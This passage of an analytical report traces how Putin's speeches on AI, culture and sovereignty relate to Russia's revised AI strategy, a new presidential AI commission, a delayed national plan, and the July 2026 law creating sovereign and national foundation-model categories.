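Large models were barely a subject in 2019. The revision added ten definitions, including "large foundation models" and "large generative models". Osadchuk explains that a foundation model has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and handles many different tasks, while a generative one works with images and video as well as text. The July 2026 law on AI uses the same threshold, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) shows. The revised strategy supports both the development and the "adaptation" of large models, and the second term leaves room for the cheaper route of starting from someone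 else's model. The strategy also calls for removing unjustified restrictions on large models, making it possible to train them on big data, and settling how far developers are liable for what the models do.

**Foreign restrictions.** In the speech, Putin complained that Western AI was too dominant in Russia. The complaint in the decree is nearly the opposite, that "unfriendly foreign countries" had restricted Russia's access to AI technologies through unfair competition. Both concerns come from dependence, but the first is about cultural bias in Western models that Russians can use freely, and the second is about Russia being unable to get what it needs to build its own. The decree's list of challenges, which includes too little computing power, weak domestic products and a lack of skilled people, mostly concerns the second problem. It is also franker than the speech, in which Putin praised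 Russia as one of the few countries with its own generative models.

*Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) lists human rights, security, technological sovereignty and support for competition among the principles of the revised strategy. All four were also in the 2019 version.

Most of the speech's practical promises reached the strategy in some form, including research into large models and the training of specialists. Supercomputer power became one of the strategy's indicators, and researchers, students and startups were to get discounted computing. Putin had also promised the discount to schoolchildren, but Werner's summary does not mention them.

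The cultural programme is much harder to find in the revised strategy. Neznamov and colleagues, TASS and Werner do not list traditional values among the additions or describe a test for whether a model neglects Russian culture, though there may be a passing reference somewhere in the 40 pages. The closest item they report is a plan to promote Russian technology and ethical standards abroad. If Putin had wanted officials to act on the cancellation of Russian culture, the obvious step would have been to have them measure it, as they were told to measure trust.

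### From culture to sovereignty

Putin kept the argument but increasingly put it in terms of sovereignty. At a meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, where he answers questions on foreign policy, he said that most AI platforms were foreign and that Russia had to develop "sovereign AI", according to HSE. He spoke of "worldview sovereignty" in 2024 and of sovereignty over values in 2025. In November 2025 he ruled out "a critical dependence" on foreign systems, according to Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025). In April 2026 he told officials that Russia had to create and develop its own foundation models, according to slides by FRC CSC (2026), a Russian computing research centre. He later warned about models trained on foreign values.

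The new wording is harder to test, because no experiment shows whether a country has sovereignty over its worldview, while anyone can check whether a chatbot can identify Tchaikovsky. It is also unclear whose worldview Putin means. Russians disagree about values, and a model that expressed only the official ones would leave out the values of many Russians.

In March 2026 a Russian proposal to restrict foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, cited the protection of "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) argues that this came more from military doctrine than from technology policy, because Russian military publications have treated the shaping of values as a security battlefield since at least 2014. If so, better Russian training data in Western models might not satisfy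 Moscow. But commercial interest could also explain the proposal, since Russian companies gain when the state restricts their foreign competitors.

The proposal fits badly with Putin's 2023 remarks on bans. He had rejected bans on developing AI, not on using foreign products, but his reason was that a country that bans a technology falls behind. A Russian programmer who loses access to the best foreign model falls behind in much the same way.

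## How far have Putin's speeches set Mintsifry's agenda?

In March 2026, a draft law by Mintsifry, the digital ministry, proposed restricting foreign AI. Its heavy use of Putin's vocabulary could suggest that the ministry was simply carrying out his speeches, but Putin may mostly announce what Sber, the government's staff and the ministry have already prepared. Work that began before a speech can't have come from it. Work that began afterward is weaker evidence of Putin's influence, because officials help write a president's speeches and may put their own plans into them.

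### Data Economy and the federal project

The decree of February 2024 gave officials until 1 July 2024 to write AI into a national project. That project was Data Economy, which runs from 2025 to 2030. It replaced Digital Economy, which ran from 2018 to 2024, according to the article *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) by Paschenko, a lawyer at Kuban State University. Paschenko links the new project to instructions that Putin issued on 30 March 2024, after his yearly address to parliament.

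These dates suggest that Putin was announcing work already scheduled. The Digital Economy programme was due to end in 2024, so officials would have needed a successor for 2025 even without his AI Journey speech in November 2023 or the decree. The speech and the decree may have increased the share of AI in the new programme.

The order did not go only to Mintsifry. The Ministry of Economic Development ran the AI project under Digital Economy, and it also funds research. HSE University's AI Research Centre, for example, is developing a model under one of the ministry's grants. The ministry probably kept this role when Data Economy began, though a grant to one university is weak evidence of who controls the rest of the money. Akimov's 2019 estimate does not establish the budget either, because he made it before the project existed.

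Universities produced 8,500 AI graduates in 2025, 20% more than planned, according to the government's press service, quoted by Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the parliament's newspaper. That is slightly above a straight line from the 2022 figure to the strategy's 2030 target. But universities can raise the number by relabelling existing degrees, and the figure doesn't show how many graduates can build a model.

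### A headquarters above the ministry

On 19 November 2025 Putin told the government and his own administration to create a single headquarters for AI. According to *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a note by the Russian law firm KKMP, he said the government's existing analytical centre, formally under Mintsifry, lacked the administrative resources to run the field. He wanted a body that could set tasks, get them done and check the results.

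The centre was then five months old. Paschenko writes that the government had created it in June 2025 on the basis of its own Analytical Centre. Mintsifry may therefore have had little control over it from the start.

Putin's written instructions of 3 January 2026 gave the government until 1 June to prepare and approve a national plan for introducing AI, which he had also requested in the speech. On 6 February a presidential aide, Alexey Dyumin, told a State Council meeting that Putin had ordered a commission on AI, according to the Institute of the Information Society, IIS (2026). Putin signed the decree creating the commission on 26 February, fourteen weeks after the speech.

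Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister who runs the government's staff, and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, co-chair the commission. According to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard*, digital minister Shadayev is an ordinary member, with the same rank as the defence minister, the finance minister, the director of the FSB (the security service) and Gref, the head of Sber, Russia's largest bank.

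There is a reasonable case for putting someone above Mintsifry. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* lists foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and electricity among the commission's concerns. A deputy prime minister has a better chance of getting a data centre connected to the grid than a digital minister, who can't order the energy ministry to do it.

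On 6 March Prime Minister Mishustin approved the members of a second body, a government subcommittee on AI led by Grigorenko, with Shadayev again a member. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026) describes three levels, with the presidential commission at the top, the subcommittee handling operations, and groups under regional governors. The subcommittee's tasks included developing criteria for Russian AI models and planning support for the industry. Twelve days after Mishustin's approval, Mintsifry published a draft law covering both subjects.

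The dates support the view that Putin's speech led to the creation of the headquarters. Russia had no such commission before he asked for one, and it was set up within about three months. But he directed a transfer of power away from the ministry. His request went to the government and the presidential administration, and a senior official from each now co-chairs the commission. Their offices may well have helped draft the request.

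### A plan that missed its deadline

The national plan moved much more slowly. On 10 April 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, Putin met officials and the heads of IT companies at the Kremlin. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) still describes the plan as one the government would develop. Putin also asked for a way to fund AI with money from the state, state corporations and private business, and wanted to use the defence sector's resources. Ministry heads were to report publicly on their use of AI and show specific solutions. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* adds that they would demonstrate working systems every year instead of submitting formal written replies.

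A live demonstration is a good idea because a minister can fill a written report with pilot projects that nobody uses, while a demonstration at least requires a product. It would still not show whether the product saves money or makes better decisions than the officials it replaces.

The government missed the June deadline. On 30 September, Grigorenko's subcommittee was still considering the plan's indicators for 2027 to 2030. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, reported more than 170 indicators across 16 sectors, with 32 agencies responsible for meeting them. The plan also includes a list of rules to relax, which working groups of officials and AI companies drew up, and a section on support for developers and for companies that adopt AI.

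Grigorenko said the plan would let the government judge the real effect of AI rather than count new products. That would be an improvement on the 2019 strategy. But the agencies that have to meet the targets will probably supply much of the data, and the number of departments using AI is much easier to report than the effect on their work.

On 8 October Grigorenko expected the government to adopt the plan within a month. He told Vesti that the government had to adopt it in 2026 because officials were already preparing budgets around it, and that many of its measures had in practice begun. On 24 November Mishustin announced that the draft was ready (RIA Novosti, 2026). Two days later, at AI Journey, Putin asked for a national action plan.

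Putin's part in the plan changed over the year. In November 2025 he ordered a plan, which the government spent the next year preparing. By the time he asked for its approval in November 2026, officials had drafted it, were budgeting for it and had partly started it. The missed deadline also shows the limits of a presidential instruction, since Putin can make ministries produce a plan but evidently couldn't make 32 agencies agree on one by 1 June.

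### From sovereignty in speeches to sovereignty in law

Putin called for "sovereign AI" at the Valdai club before Mintsifry put the word "sovereign" into a bill. Officials treated such remarks as a mandate. According to IIS, when Dyumin announced the commission in February, he quoted Putin as saying that AI was a matter of "state, technological, and, in general, value sovereignty".

Parliament, however, had begun work on an AI law before Putin's speech in November 2025. In April the State Duma, the lower house, was discussing a bill that would have banned AI systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and made developers liable for harm. www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025) reports that the bill was meant to carry out the strategy as revised in 2024. By September a Duma working group had proposed a definition of AI, according to www1.ru (2025).

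Mintsifry published its own draft on 18 March 2026, the first from a federal ministry. It was broad. KKMP's summary describes these main parts:

- **Russian models.** Sovereign and national models had to go through every stage of development and training in Russia, on datasets that Russians had compiled there. The draft set the same conditions for both kinds and named no specific benefits for either.
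- **Trusted models.** State information systems and the state's important critical infrastructure could use only models from a special register, after checks that included the FSB's security requirements.
- **Labelling.** AI services had to mark what they generated, in a form that people could see and another that machines could read. Large platforms had to look for the mark and, if it was missing, add it or delete the material.
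- **Liability.** Developers, operators and service owners would answer for illegal results if they knew, or should have known, that such results were possible.
- **Citizens' rights.** People could learn when a machine had made a decision about them, appeal against it, and in some cases insist on a human alternative.

Paschenko criticised the draft for leaving its most important rules, including safety requirements and the criteria for judging risk, to later government acts. He also thought the categories of sovereign, national and trusted models were too vague. The criticism was fair, especially because a company could hardly decide whether to seek sovereign status when the draft did not distinguish it from national status.

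An objection from lawyers who advise Putin probably changed the text more than any other. According to the law firm Denuo's summary, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the basis of copyright. One problem was a rule that would have protected any "original" creation, whether a person or an automated system had made it. The industry had a more practical complaint about the lack of fully sovereign models.

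By June officials had cut the bill to 13 articles and removed the provisions on trusted models. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that they had also dropped mandatory labelling and put off settling the disputes over copyright, liability, data centres and cross-border models. According to the Hungarian site wigner.hu, Mintsifry said it had left several of these matters to later sector-specific laws.

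The bill then moved quickly. It reached the Duma on 25 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) records, and passed its third reading on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and the signed law appeared on 26 July.

### Sovereign and national models

The law covers only large foundation models. To qualify as either sovereign or national, such a model must have a Russian developer, meaning a company in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half the votes. The developer must process users' requests and keep their data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The remaining conditions differ, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) and Denuo explain:

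| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The Russian developer carries out every stage | The Russian developer sets and changes the essential characteristics, which the government will list |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence, including other large models |
| Repeating the work | The developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training | Not required |

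A company that further develops an open Chinese model such as Qwen could therefore seek national status, but not sovereign status. The conditions that the law firms describe do not cover chips, so a model could apparently count as sovereign while running on American processors, as long as a Russian company owns the building that houses them.

Both statuses bring much the same benefits. Developers can receive state support, including money, property and guarantees, and easier access to state data for training. They may also train models on copyrighted works without infringing copyright, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available without technical barriers. Denuo expects this use to be free, so authors and publishers will in effect subsidise Russian models.

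The largest benefit may be a protected market. The government can reserve some uses for sovereign models, for national models, or for either kind. State information systems are the likely first case, but *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) warns that the list could grow. The law does not ban foreign models, so these reserved uses are the main way it could push them out. Systems that already use a large model on 1 March 2027 have until September 2032 to switch, if they keep their data in Russia.

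bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) called the law an inadvertent admission that Russia has next to nothing in sovereign AI. That goes too far as a reading of the law, because a government can define a category in the hope that companies will fill it. But the national category is a real concession. In April Putin had demanded that developers carry out the full cycle of creating and training foundation models without relying on foreign libraries, www1.ru reported. Three months later he signed a law that supports models built on foreign ones.

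Putin did get something he had wanted since 2023. Both kinds of model must pass a check for compliance with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", though the government has yet to set the procedure. The 2024 revision of the strategy seems to have contained no such check. The check doesn't address Putin's original complaint about missing Russian literature, since a model could pass by refusing to discuss certain subjects, even if it couldn't answer questions about Chekhov.

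### Is labelling mandatory?

Reports on the law conflict because the March draft required labels and the final version does not. Under the law, people who make audio or visual material with a large model have the right to add a notice saying so. Thotahewage and Tarasenko, Pepeliaev Group and Denuo all read the law this way, and Interfax also reported that it allows users to add labels.

One duty remains, which probably explains some of the confusion. Sites and apps where people post their own material must make labelling possible if they have more than 500,000 Russian users a day and meet a few other conditions, but they do not have to check whether anyone uses the option. This protects the public very little, because someone who makes a deepfake to deceive people will not label it voluntarily. The labelling rules and the rules on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027,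 so the law's main categories were not yet in force in November 2026.

### Who decides now?

Putin's language came before the ministry's draft and remained in the law, which suggests that his speeches set the direction. The dates of the Duma's work, however, suggest that they did not set the law itself. It is harder to tell what caused the cuts between March and July. On 10 April, five days before public consultation on the draft closed, Putin said that regulation should stimulate innovation and not hinder it, Business Magazine reported. The later bill did that, but objections from his civil-law council would have forced large cuts anyway.

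The law also left Mintsifry with a modest role. The president approves the national strategy. The government as a whole chooses the support measures, decides which uses to reserve for Russian models and controls access to state data. Mintsifry analyses how large models are developing, works on improving the rules, advises other state bodies and proposes incentives, according to Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported that the ministry is also testing AI agents that help officials analyse laws and documents. Mintsifry can still have a lot of influence through its work on the rules, because whoever drafts the details often settles what they mean, but its proposals now go to bodies that Grigorenko runs.

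Companies also still help make policy. Firm.One notes that the law allows developers of sovereign and national models to help write ethical rules for AI and propose changes to state policy. Sber and Yandex, the most obvious candidates for either status, could help shape the rules that protect their own market. Firm.One also warns that state support and reserved uses could make such developers dominant enough to draw the competition authority's attention.

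Putin seems content with this arrangement. On 26 November 2026, four months after signing a law that defines a sovereign model, he told the government and business to propose ways to develop sovereign AI, and said it was important for companies to unite and offer the government the right solutions, RIA Novosti reported. He had chosen the goal years earlier but was still asking others how to reach it, and he asked business and the whole government rather than Mintsifry alone.
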